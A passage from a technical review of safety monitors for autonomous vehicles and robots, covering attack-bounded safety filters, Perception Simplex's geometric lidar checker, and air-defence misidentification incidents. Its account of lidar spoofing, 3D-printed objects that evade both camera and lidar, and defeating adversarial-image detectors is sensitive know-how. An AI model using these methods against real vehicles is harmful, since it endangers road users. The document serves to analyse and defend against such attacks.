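| Measurement-robust | Safe, but more cautious than GUARDIAN | Found no acceptable command at times |
| Robust | Safe, but equally cautious at both limits | Guarantee covers only an enlarged set |
| Adaptive robust | Left the safe set at the lower limit | Guarantee covers only an enlarged set |
| GUARDIAN | Safe, and reached the upper target | Safe |

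GUARDIAN benefits from calculating the error separately for each measurement, so it can be cautious at the lower limit and permissive at the upper one. But the measurement-robust filter received the same state bounds and was still more cautious, which suggests that GUARDIAN's worst-case rule also helps. The example is small, and the competing filters were not designed for adversarial attacks, as Rober and colleagues point out. It is good evidence of how the methods differ, but only weakly indicates how they would rank on a real vehicle.

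GUARDIAN's proof covers only one scalar command, such as a steering angle. The landmark vehicle had two commands, but its motion separated into two independent problems. Calculating $V$ usually requires a grid over all the state variables, so the work grows exponentially with their number. The verification software takes longer for larger networks, and an image of 128 pixels is much smaller than the output of a car's camera.

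The most serious restriction is that the attack bound must be known. A limit of 0.021 per pixel describes an attacker who slightly alters a digital image. A sticker, a projected pattern or a bright light can change some pixels by almost the full range, and a bound that large would usually make the box too wide to be useful. The method also needs a bound on the network's error on genuine images. Rober and colleagues assume that calibration after training can provide it, but calibration covers only the conditions present in the calibration images.

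### Noise and delay in humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have many moving parts that could each hit something, so a safety filter has to satisfy many conditions at once. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) tested six filters on a simulated Unitree G1 robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They corrupted the robot's distances to obstacles just before each filter used them, by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10 or by delaying the data by up to ten simulation steps.

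The filters ranked differently under noise and under delay. Collisions rose sharply under low and medium noise for a potential-field filter, which pushes the robot away from nearby obstacles, but this filter had the fewest collisions under delay. A filter based on the safe set algorithm, which keeps a safety index within limits, coped well with noise but had the most collisions under the longest delay. The barrier-function filter stayed fairly stable under noise.

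Random noise of this kind has no upper limit, so no fixed margin covers all of it. With a margin of three standard deviations, about one reading in 740 would overstate the distance by more than the margin. In a run of 2,000 steps, that is two or three readings for each obstacle distance.

The filters also failed with accurate data. The barrier-function filter had no time steps in collision when there were five obstacles, 35 when there were 15, and 106 when there were 30. The software repeatedly reported that it had found no solution, but Ghosh and colleagues did not count how often. Their preprint covers one task, and long run times limited them to a few runs. It shows that a ranking of filters made with clean data may not hold when a sensor has a problem, but it doesn't establish which filter is best.

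### When two possible states need opposite commands

Braking is right at every possible distance to the wall, but a steering command can be right for one possible state and wrong for another. Suppose the taxiing aircraft may be either at the left edge of the runway, heading left, or at the right edge, heading right. A right turn keeps it on the runway in the first case but takes it off in the second, and going straight takes it off in both.

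The barrier conditions then contradict each other. For example, one might require steering at least 5 degrees to the right and the other at least 5 degrees to the left. A larger margin makes this worse because the command has to suit more states. Tan and colleagues accept that under some attacks the system risks becoming unsafe whatever command it receives.

GUARDIAN's guarantee also fails here, because the doubtful states no longer all require control in the same direction. In the example with one state variable, the guarantee holds unless the possible states extend past about 0.99 at both ends. A real aircraft could stop on the runway, but the simulation fixed its speed. Braking would be safe in both cases, although the filter would then have to control two inputs, which the proof doesn't cover.

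Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculated how much safety and usefulness a monitor can combine in such a case. Take an action that is safe in state $x$ and unsafe in state $x'$. Let $\bar{\alpha}$ be the largest acceptable probability that the monitor allows an unsafe action in $x'$, and let $1 - \beta$ be the probability that it allows this action in $x$. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance, from 0 to 1, between the data the two states produce. Then

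$$\bar{\alpha} + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

The theorem holds because the monitor's decision depends only on the data, so the probability of allowing the action can differ between the two states by at most $\delta$. If the data are identical in both states and the monitor must wrongly allow a right turn no more than 1 per cent of the time, it can also allow a necessary right turn no more than 1 per cent of the time. With $\delta = 0.5$, the limit rises to 51 per cent. Better software can't raise these limits, because the theorem covers every decision rule.

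A designer can avoid the conflict by showing in advance that the vehicle can never reach the dangerous state, by finding another action that is safe in both states, or by having the monitor hand over to a recovery controller. Wan and colleagues assume that engineers have certified the recovery controller separately, so their theorem does not solve the problem of a recovery controller that needs the same ambiguous data.

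They also found that a monitor can fail even when it tests each action correctly. Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly allowing an unsafe action, and the main controller proposes another action after every rejection. If the errors are independent and every proposal is unsafe, the monitor has a 40 per cent chance of allowing at least one of the first ten proposals, and a 92 per cent chance of allowing at least one of the first 50. The main controller doesn't need to be malicious for this to happen, since many planners try again after a rejection.

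The remedy is to calculate the whole set of allowed actions at once, keeping only those that are safe in every state the data can't exclude. Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of harm is then at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta,$$

whatever the main controller proposes. Here $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the set of possible states, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the calculation at step $t$ allows an action that is unsafe for some state in that set. The last term, $\eta$, is the remaining risk in the design itself, including the recovery controller. A calculation that uses no random sampling and checks every state in the set makes each $\varepsilon_t$ zero.

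The paper is a draft and reports no experiments, but the bound shows how reliably a statistical error limit has to hold. If a vehicle has 13 state variables and each lies within its limits 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 13 do so only 51 per cent of the time. Even a joint limit that holds at 99.9 per cent of steps would fail about 36 times an hour at ten steps a second. Under attack, $\Gamma$ also has to include the unknown probability that the attacker pushes the error past the assumed limit.

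## Checking learned perception with a second, simpler sensing chain

The filters in the previous section can allow for a wall being 10 m closer than it appears. But if a neural network fails to detect a parked lorry, the filters have no estimate to add a margin to.

The braking car's monitor would compare the car's stopping distance with the length of clear road that the perception software reports, and would let the main controller drive into the lorry. Even a perfectly verified monitor would do this, because the command would be safe if the report were correct.

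A monitor detects only the faults that its check covers. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, showed this for a different kind of fault by giving a simulated car bad route commands. A collision monitor detected none of the bad commands, and the car completed 44 per cent of its missions, the same share as with no monitor.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control with public investigation reports. In each, the system had failed to detect something in its path or had ignored it. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and so disregarded her. Four crashes are too few to show how common this fault is, and Bansal and colleagues note that it did not necessarily cause each crash.

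### How Perception Simplex works

Perception Simplex adds a second chain from the sensor to the brakes that contains no neural network. In the version that Bansal and colleagues built, the main driving software was Apollo 5.0, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu. The two chains work as follows:

1. Apollo's learned perception produces a list of objects, and Apollo plans and drives using that list.
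2. A checker runs a geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering on the lidar data and produces its own list of obstacles.
3. The checker looks for each of its obstacles in Apollo's list.
4. If an obstacle is missing from Apollo's list and the car could hit it within the time it needs to stop, the checker applies the brakes.

The checker can be simple because braking requires only the distance to an obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. The checker doesn't have to identify the obstacle. As with the braking car's range sensor, only an overestimate of the distance is dangerous, so the safety argument needs a firm limit on that error.

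The checker acts only when learned perception has missed something. If Apollo detects a deer and drives into it anyway, the checker does not intervene, because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic. A car with Perception Simplex therefore still needs an ordinary monitor for its main controller.

### What the checker is proved to detect

A lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, and each one hits the road a little further ahead than the one below it. On a flat road, the line from one point to the next is level. When a beam hits something upright, the line tilts. Depth Clustering marks a point as an obstacle if the tilt changes by more than a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10 degrees.

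Suppose two neighbouring beams hit the same upright surface. The tilt is 0 degrees on the road, some value between the last road point and the first point on the obstacle, and 90 degrees between the two points on the obstacle. At least one of the two changes in tilt must be 45 degrees or more, so the algorithm always detects the obstacle. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on the exact angles.

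Lidar beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle further away has to be taller to catch two of them. Bansal and colleagues describe this with a linear model, which the same group first published in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022). In this model, the algorithm detects every obstacle whose height $y$ at distance $x$ satisfies $y \ge ax + b$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and its mounting. Nobody can yet write down such a condition for a large neural network.

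The model gives a maximum speed. Let $D$ be the distance at which the checker is sure to detect the lowest obstacle that matters, less a safety margin, let $a_{\max}$ be the braking rate and let $L$ be the longest computing delay. The car can always stop for a stationary obstacle if its speed is at most

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(a_{\max}L)^2 + 2a_{\max}D} - a_{\max}L.$$

For an obstacle 0.75 m high, about the height of the back of a saloon car, the simulated test vehicle's limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That limit implies that $D$ is only about 21 m, although the lidar's stated range was 100 m. The braking car from the earlier sections has weaker brakes and a longer delay, so its limit with the same lidar would be about 14 m/s.

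The proof has several gaps:

- It covers the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and they could in principle discard a real obstacle.
- It covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but not a pedestrian who steps out in front of the car.
- It assumes that every beam that hits something solid within range returns a usable echo.

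Weather can violate the last assumption. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. With 10 m of range in haze, the test vehicle's speed limit would fall to about 12 m/s. With 1 m in dense fog, the guarantee would no longer hold, because the algorithm needs at least one point on the road in front of the obstacle and the lowest beam reached the road 3.9 m ahead. The car also needs a measurement of its lidar's current range, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other methods.

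### Tests of Perception Simplex

Bansal and colleagues first ran the checker's algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the main lidar. The algorithm adequately detected 7,402 of them, according to an automatic comparison. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss, because in 153 cases the label was too large or out of place, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes.

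The 7,565 cases include the same vehicles in successive frames, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases, which would put the miss rate below about one in 2,500 at 95 per cent confidence. They also don't establish the miss rate in rain or fog.

They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 m away. In a third of the runs, they deleted the stationary vehicle from Apollo's list of objects. Below 17.71 m/s, the car with the checker collided only when braking from the start would not have prevented the collision either. Above that speed, it collided more often than a car that braked from the start.

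The speed limit in these tests was based on an assumed computing delay of 0.01 s. The slowest times that Bansal and colleagues measured for detection and checking add up to 0.048 s, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s. The difference is small, but a formal guarantee has to be based on the longer delay.

### How Synergistic Simplex reduces needless stops

The checker in Perception Simplex has no information about where the lanes are, so it may brake for a car parked safely beside the road. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the two chains exchange information to avoid this.

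In one direction, the learned system sends lane positions to the checker. The checker still brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and does not respond to anything further away. In the other direction, the checker reports the missed obstacle to the planner and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the checker's test, the car follows it. Otherwise, the checker brakes.

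The second exchange is easy to prove safe because the car only carries out plans that the checker has verified. The first is harder because safety standards normally forbid a trusted component from relying on unverified data. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a network of functions, with arrows showing where a fault can spread. They prove that the checker may use a learned function's output if no path of arrows connects that function to the obstacle detector. The guarantee against missed obstacles still holds in that case, as long as the lane data are correct. The checker may not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then affect both the checker and the detector.

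The researchers tested the lane exchange in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each entry in the table. To simulate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| | Learned system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision, obstacle in the lane | 10 | 0 | 0 |
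| Runs with a collision, obstacle beside the lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Perception Simplex therefore stopped needlessly in nine runs out of ten, and Synergistic Simplex in three. Completed runs also took longer with both designs, rising from about 10.5 to 15 seconds. With the obstacle in the lane, neither design finished the route, because each run ended when the car braked to a stop. The learned system in CARLA could not accept instructions to replan, so the researchers tested these instructions in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car got past the missed obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

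Lane data clearly reduced needless stops in one arranged scene, but the tests don't measure how often either design would stop needlessly in ordinary traffic, since they included no other moving vehicles and used an obstacle placed where it would cause trouble.

But Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error alone causes unsafe behaviour with probability 0.1, an unchecked missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9, and a lane error misleads the checker half the time. By the paper's formulas, the probability of unsafe behaviour when both faults are present is 0.91 with no checker, 0.1 with Perception Simplex and about 0.5 with Synergistic Simplex.

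Bansal and colleagues exclude this double fault from the guarantees of both designs. They justify relying on lane detection by comparing it to the brakes, which every such design assumes will work. But in their tests, one neural network detected both lanes and objects from the same camera and lidar data. The two outputs are independent in the sense that neither is calculated from the other, but a dazzled camera could corrupt both.

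### Shared causes of failure

The case for a second chain rests on the hope that the two will not miss the same obstacle. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, calculate how much depends on this. If each chain misses an obstacle with a small probability $p$, the probability that both miss it is

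$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \rho p + p^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. For rare misses, $\rho$ is roughly the share of one chain's misses that the other shares because of a common cause. With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Obstacles that both chains miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 |
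| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

If only 5 per cent of misses share a cause, the pair is about 50 times worse than the independent calculation suggests.

Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between the errors of paired neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Giving the networks different designs hardly changed the correlation, and training them on separate data lowered it only to 0.57 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Showing them the same three-dimensional object from different sides, as a stand-in for different sensors, helped more but still left too much correlation. Training the networks to make different errors could bring the average correlation to zero, but it made each network less accurate.

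These were small academic data sets, and both members of each pair were neural networks. A geometric checker fails for different reasons, such as a low obstacle or a weak echo, so its misses are probably much less correlated with those of a learned detector. That is a good reason to prefer it to a second network, but a claim of zero correlation would still need evidence.

Engineers would have to test a pair of chains on about 3 million obstacles, without both missing the same one, to show directly with 95 per cent confidence that the pair misses no more than one obstacle in a million. If the chains were independent, testing each one on about 3,700 obstacles would be enough. But showing that the correlation between their misses is low enough to justify the smaller test takes about as much data as the direct test.

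Engineers can at least check the design for shared causes of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists several faults that can affect cameras, lidar and radar alike, including vibration that misaligns the sensors, wrong time stamps and lost data packets. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) suggests using different kinds of sensor and separate training data to support a claim of independence, and explicitly modelling any known common cause.

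Many cars merge camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the surroundings. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that the sensors are then redundant but not independent, because software that expects all three may fail when mud covers the camera. It recommends separate channels that can each drive the car alone.

### When an attacker spoofs the checker's lidar

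An attacker looks for causes of failure that both sensing chains share, which random tests rarely hit. Perception Simplex does not claim to withstand attacks. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues considered only benign faults and noted that lidar spoofing can violate their assumption about echoes. The 2026 design assumes that every sensor works correctly.

If an attacker hides an obstacle from the lidar, as Sato and colleagues did with a moving car, the checker has no obstacle to compare with the learned system's list, and the car depends entirely on learned perception. A camera may still detect the obstacle, but the learned system in the CARLA tests also used lidar, so the same attack could weaken both chains. An attacker can also stop the car by creating a false obstacle in the lane, because the checker brakes when learned perception appears to have missed something.

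Combining sensors stops some of these attacks. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that earlier lidar spoofing attacks did not work against systems that also used a camera. They then designed an attack that did work, using the fact that a camera measures direction well but distance poorly. They placed false lidar points along the line of sight to a real vehicle. The points matched the direction of the vehicle in the camera image, so the system could put the vehicle at the wrong distance. All eight perception algorithms they tested were vulnerable, including those that used lidar alone.

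An attacker can also fool both sensors with one object. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used optimisation to find shapes that learned camera and lidar detectors both miss, and 3D-printed some of them. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, and a simulated car running Apollo hit the object in every run.

That result is a good argument for a geometric checker. The shape exploits what the networks learned, whereas Depth Clustering detects any solid surface that is tall and steep enough. To defeat the checker too, the attacker would need something different, such as a surface that absorbs the laser light or reflects it away. Bansal and colleagues list such surfaces among the exceptions to their model.

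The checker's remaining weakness is its single sensor. A second checker using radar would force the attacker to hide the obstacle from both, provided the car brakes when either detects an obstacle. As with the earlier pair of range sensors, the extra sensor would also give the attacker another way to stop the car. Bansal and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

### Detecting unfamiliar and adversarial images

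Designers can also add detectors that monitor the neural network itself and raise an alarm when its input looks unfamiliar or altered. These detectors differ in what they measure.

| What the detector measures | When it raises an alarm | What an informed attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| The network's confidence in its answer | Confidence is low | Finds an image that produces a confident mistake |
| Agreement among several networks | They disagree | Finds an image that misleads all of them in the same way |
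| How far the network's internal values lie from those for training images | The distance is large | Keeps the internal values close to familiar ones |
| How much the answer changes when software blurs or compresses the image | The change is large | Finds an alteration that survives the blurring |

These detectors can work well on images that nobody designed to defeat them, such as snow-covered roads shown to a system trained on summer images, but they do much worse against an attacker who knows about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they examined. The attacker already searches for a small change that makes the network wrong, and only has to add the goal of not triggering the detector.

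*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about such detectors. Suppose a detector catches every harmful change up to size $\epsilon$. Given an image that an attacker has changed by at most $\epsilon/2$, one could search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts. The search will succeed because the original image is among them and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the network must classify it correctly. A reliable detector would therefore yield a classifier that resists changes half as large, although the search could take impractically long. Researchers have found robust classifiers very hard to build, so a detector that seems to solve the problem easily has probably not been tested against a strong enough attack.

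Even without an attacker, a network can miss a pedestrian in an ordinary street scene and handle a strange scene correctly, so an image's unfamiliarity does not reliably indicate an error. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images by how certain the two networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors was 0.99 or higher in the eighth of images on which they were most certain, compared with 0.23 to 0.45 in the eighth on which they were least certain. The networks make few errors when both are certain, but checking for low confidence or disagreement would not reveal those errors.

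Bansal and colleagues (2026) likewise note that uncertainty estimates can flag doubtful outputs but give no deterministic guarantee. An engineer can calculate before a journey that the geometric checker will detect a 0.75 m obstacle at 21 m. For a detector of unfamiliar images, the engineer has only a success rate on past images, and an attacker has no reason to produce images like those. The detector's alarm also doesn't show where the missed obstacle is, so the car can respond only by slowing down or stopping.

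Such a detector can still support the checker. If it recognises haze, for example, the car can lower its speed limit to suit the lidar's shorter range before an obstacle comes into view.

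## Perception errors in target identification

A car should brake for anything solid in its lane, so the geometric checker in the previous section does not need to identify obstacles. Before an air-defence battery fires, however, a person or a program has to decide what an object is and which side it belongs to, and no sensor measures either directly.

### From a detection to a lawful target

The decision has four stages:

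1. **Detection.** A radar echo or a patch of an image indicates that something is there.
2. **Tracking.** Software links successive detections into a track, a record of one object's position, height and speed over time.
3. **Classification.** A person or a program assigns the track to a type, such as an airliner, a fighter or a cruise missile.
4. **Judgement.** A commander decides whether the object is a lawful target, which also depends on what it is doing and who is nearby.

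Each stage usually treats the previous stage's output as true. Suppose a fighter and an airliner cross on the radar screen and the tracking software swaps their labels. The classifier then uses the fighter's history of fast turns to identify the airliner as a fighter, and the commander assesses the airliner using the same wrong history.

A classifier's reported confidence doesn't account for earlier tracking mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time on correct tracks and half the time on mixed-up ones. If one track in ten is mixed up, it is right only 90.5 per cent of the time overall, but it may still report 95 per cent confidence.

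Better sensors help with the first three stages but can't complete the fourth. A perfect image of a lorry doesn't show whether the lorry carries ammunition or flour, and a correctly classified soldier may be trying to surrender.

Military forces partly solve this problem with identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship or air-defence battery sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with the right code. This reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is ambiguous, because the aircraft could be an enemy, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or an airliner whose equipment cannot decode the signal.

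### When most alarms are false

Suppose a radar picture contains 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. On average it flags 9.5 hostile tracks and 19.8 others, so only about a third of its roughly 29 alarms are correct. A supplier could still truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy, because the classifier labels that share of all tracks correctly.

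In general, if a share $p$ of tracks is hostile, the classifier catches a share $t$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

When hostile tracks are rare, $p$ is small and false alarms make up most of the denominator. The share of hostile labels that are correct therefore depends on the surroundings as much as on the classifier, and a share that is acceptable in an exercise full of simulated enemies may fall sharply over a busy airport.

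The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, reviewed the performance of the Patriot, a ground-based missile system that the coalition deployed against Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The classifier in the example would have wrongly flagged 820 of those sorties, and only about 1 per cent of its alarms would have been correct.

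Patriot did far better than that, firing on friendly aircraft in two incidents, or about once in 20,500 flights. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that such incidents made up 18 per cent of all engagements (two out of eleven) and called the rate unacceptable. To keep mistaken engagements to one in 100, Patriot could have fired on no more than one friendly flight in about 450,000. Demonstrating that rate at 95 per cent confidence would take some 1.4 million friendly flights without a mistake, about 33 times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

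Counting flights also understates the number of opportunities for a mistake, because one flight could pass several of the roughly 60 batteries in the field. The board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft.

### Decoys and camouflage

A decoy is a cheap object that looks like a target. If 50 decoys are added to the 1,000 tracks and the classifier flags 80 per cent of the decoys, it raises 40 more alarms. The share of alarms that point to a real threat then falls from about a third to a seventh.

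Camouflage has the opposite aim but also lowers the share of alarms that are correct, because it removes correct alarms and leaves the false ones. Adversarial camouflage, a pattern computed to mislead a particular image model, has the same effect. An enemy might also put patterns on harmless objects to make them look hostile. The table starts from the example above and changes one thing at a time.

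| Change | Hostile tracks flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Only 1 hostile track in 1,000 | 0.95 | 20.0 | 5% |
| 100 hostile tracks in 1,000 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 50 decoys added | 9.5 | 59.8 | 14% |
| Camouflage cuts the catch rate to 50% | 5 | 19.8 | 20% |
| Patterns raise wrong flags to 10% | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |

The defender can demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose a stricter threshold halves the share of decoys flagged to 40 per cent and cuts the share of ordinary tracks wrongly flagged to 0.5 per cent, but also means that only 70 per cent of hostile tracks are flagged. The share of alarms that are correct then rises from 14 to 22 per cent, though whether that justifies missing three attackers in ten depends on what the attackers carry.

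Decoys also use up the enemy's ammunition. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. That number comes from a party to the war, but a cruise missile clearly costs far more than a wooden copy. A decoy can work even if close inspection would expose it, because it only has to look real until the other side decides whether to fire.

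### Five shootdowns

Accident investigations show where identification has failed. The table separates errors in the sensor, the software, the identification equipment and the human decision.

| Case | Sensor | Software | Identification equipment | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | No error established | Classified aircraft as missiles | IFF performed very poorly | Trusted the software |
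| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Measured the aircraft correctly | Worked as designed | An operator linked another aircraft's reply to the airliner | Reported a climb as a descent |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Direction wrong by about 105 degrees | Unknown | Unknown | Fired without the required approval |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Reduced radar coverage | Did not always match IFF replies to tracks | IFF failed intermittently | Fired despite signs that the jets were friendly |
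| Flight 8243, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriots shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Defense Science Board, the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

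The British board of inquiry traced part of the Tornado error to the classification rules. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq might have had, so the rules were broad enough to fit a descending jet. According to The Register (2004), the British defence ministry's findings also linked the shootdown to a failure of the Tornado's IFF, and described inexperienced soldiers who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

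IFF should have caught the software's error, but the Defense Science Board found that its military mode had performed very poorly. The same problem had appeared in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The second safeguard was information from other units, but the links between Patriot, ships and radar aircraft were too weak to provide a shared picture of the battlefield, so a battery could be operating almost alone.

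Only the operators were left to catch a misidentification, but the Army had trained them to trust the software. Designers had made the engagement procedure largely automatic because a heavy missile attack leaves no time for discussion. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills crews needed to track everything else in the air.

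The automatic design did its main job, which was to stop ballistic missiles. Patriots successfully engaged eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths. A system slower to fire might have avoided hitting the two aircraft but let a missile through. The board still recommended giving operators more control, along with repairing IFF and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

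The corridors are probably the soundest of these ideas, because they don't depend on the classifier. More operator control helps only if the operators have information that the software lacks. If they see the same track with the same wrong label, their agreement adds almost nothing. People in full control also misidentify things. In the board's third incident, a U.S. pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

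### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the U.S. cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code.

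Members of the crew reported a descending F-14 fighter. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. He had left the interrogator set to the distance where the airliner first appeared instead of moving it with the track. The investigation attributed the misreadings to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

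A monitor could have caught part of this error by comparing the descent the crew reported with the recorded height, which was correct. The conflict would have given the captain a reason to doubt the report, though it would not have shown that the aircraft was an airliner, since a fighter can climb too. Such a comparison is useless when the measurement itself is wrong, as it was in Tehran in 2020.

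### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed U.S. forces, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit was a Tor-M1, a tracked launcher with its own radar. According to Janes, its crew had moved it and failed to realign it with north.

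Iran's civil aviation authority, in its *Factual Report* of July 2020, put the resulting error at 107 degrees. The operator saw a target at an azimuth of 250 degrees, roughly west-south-west, on a course of 52 degrees. Subtracting the error gives

$$250^\circ - 107^\circ = 143^\circ, \qquad 52^\circ - 107^\circ + 360^\circ = 305^\circ.$$

The aircraft was south-east of the unit, in the direction of the airport, and flying north-west. On the operator's screen, the departing airliner appeared to be approaching from Iraq.

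This error turned every object on the screen by the same angle, so only an outside reference could reveal it, as with the car's constant range error.

Other flights that morning could have revealed the error. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, which uses a figure of 105 degrees for the error, counts nine earlier departures from the airport, four of them after Iran says the unit moved. Each of those four would have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and anyone who compared the screen with the list of departures could have noticed the discrepancy. The Canadian investigators conclude that the unit's commanders very likely missed several chances to notice it.

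The misalignment also doesn't fully explain the misidentification. *Operator Action #2*, a chapter of the same Canadian report, cites missile experts who say it should not have affected the target's apparent speed or climb. An airliner climbing after take-off behaves quite unlike an incoming cruise missile. The investigators think the operator may have fixated on the sector he believed faced Iraq. They also caution that nobody outside Iran knows how precisely the unit displayed height, and that such screens typically show an unidentified target only as an icon.

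The airliner's transponder was working, but the launcher may not have been able to use it. Civilian transponders respond to signals in one radio band, while Russian-made identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment is known to send its signals in another. The Canadian investigators could not establish whether this launcher had IFF equipment, because Iran gave them no access to the launcher's recorders.

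Iran's procedures required the operator to get approval from a coordination centre before firing. He tried to report the target within 30 seconds of detecting it, but Janes notes that, by Iran's account, the message never arrived. He fired two missiles without receiving an answer. If the message had arrived, the centre might have recognised the flight it had cleared for take-off minutes earlier. A rule that silence means "do not fire" would have saved the aircraft, though a crew that expects an attack will be tempted to treat a lost connection as part of that attack. The Canadian investigators found no evidence that jamming had disrupted communications.

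AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) summarises Iran's explanation as a wrong alignment plus a failure by military personnel to follow procedure. Global Affairs Canada finds that much too narrow. Senior officials had put missile units on high alert next to an international airport and kept the airspace open, having judged the risk of misidentification to be low. The Canadian criticism is convincing, given the nine earlier departures. Leaving one operator to tell airliners from missiles all night creates the conditions for an accident before he makes any mistake.

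### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the U.S. cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet survived by ejecting just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

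Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the group with drones and cruise missiles that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for a cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes problems at every stage of identification. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The ship's IFF failed intermittently, sometimes displaying old data or failing to match replies to the right tracks. Link 16, the network the ships and jets use to share their positions, had also been dropping out.

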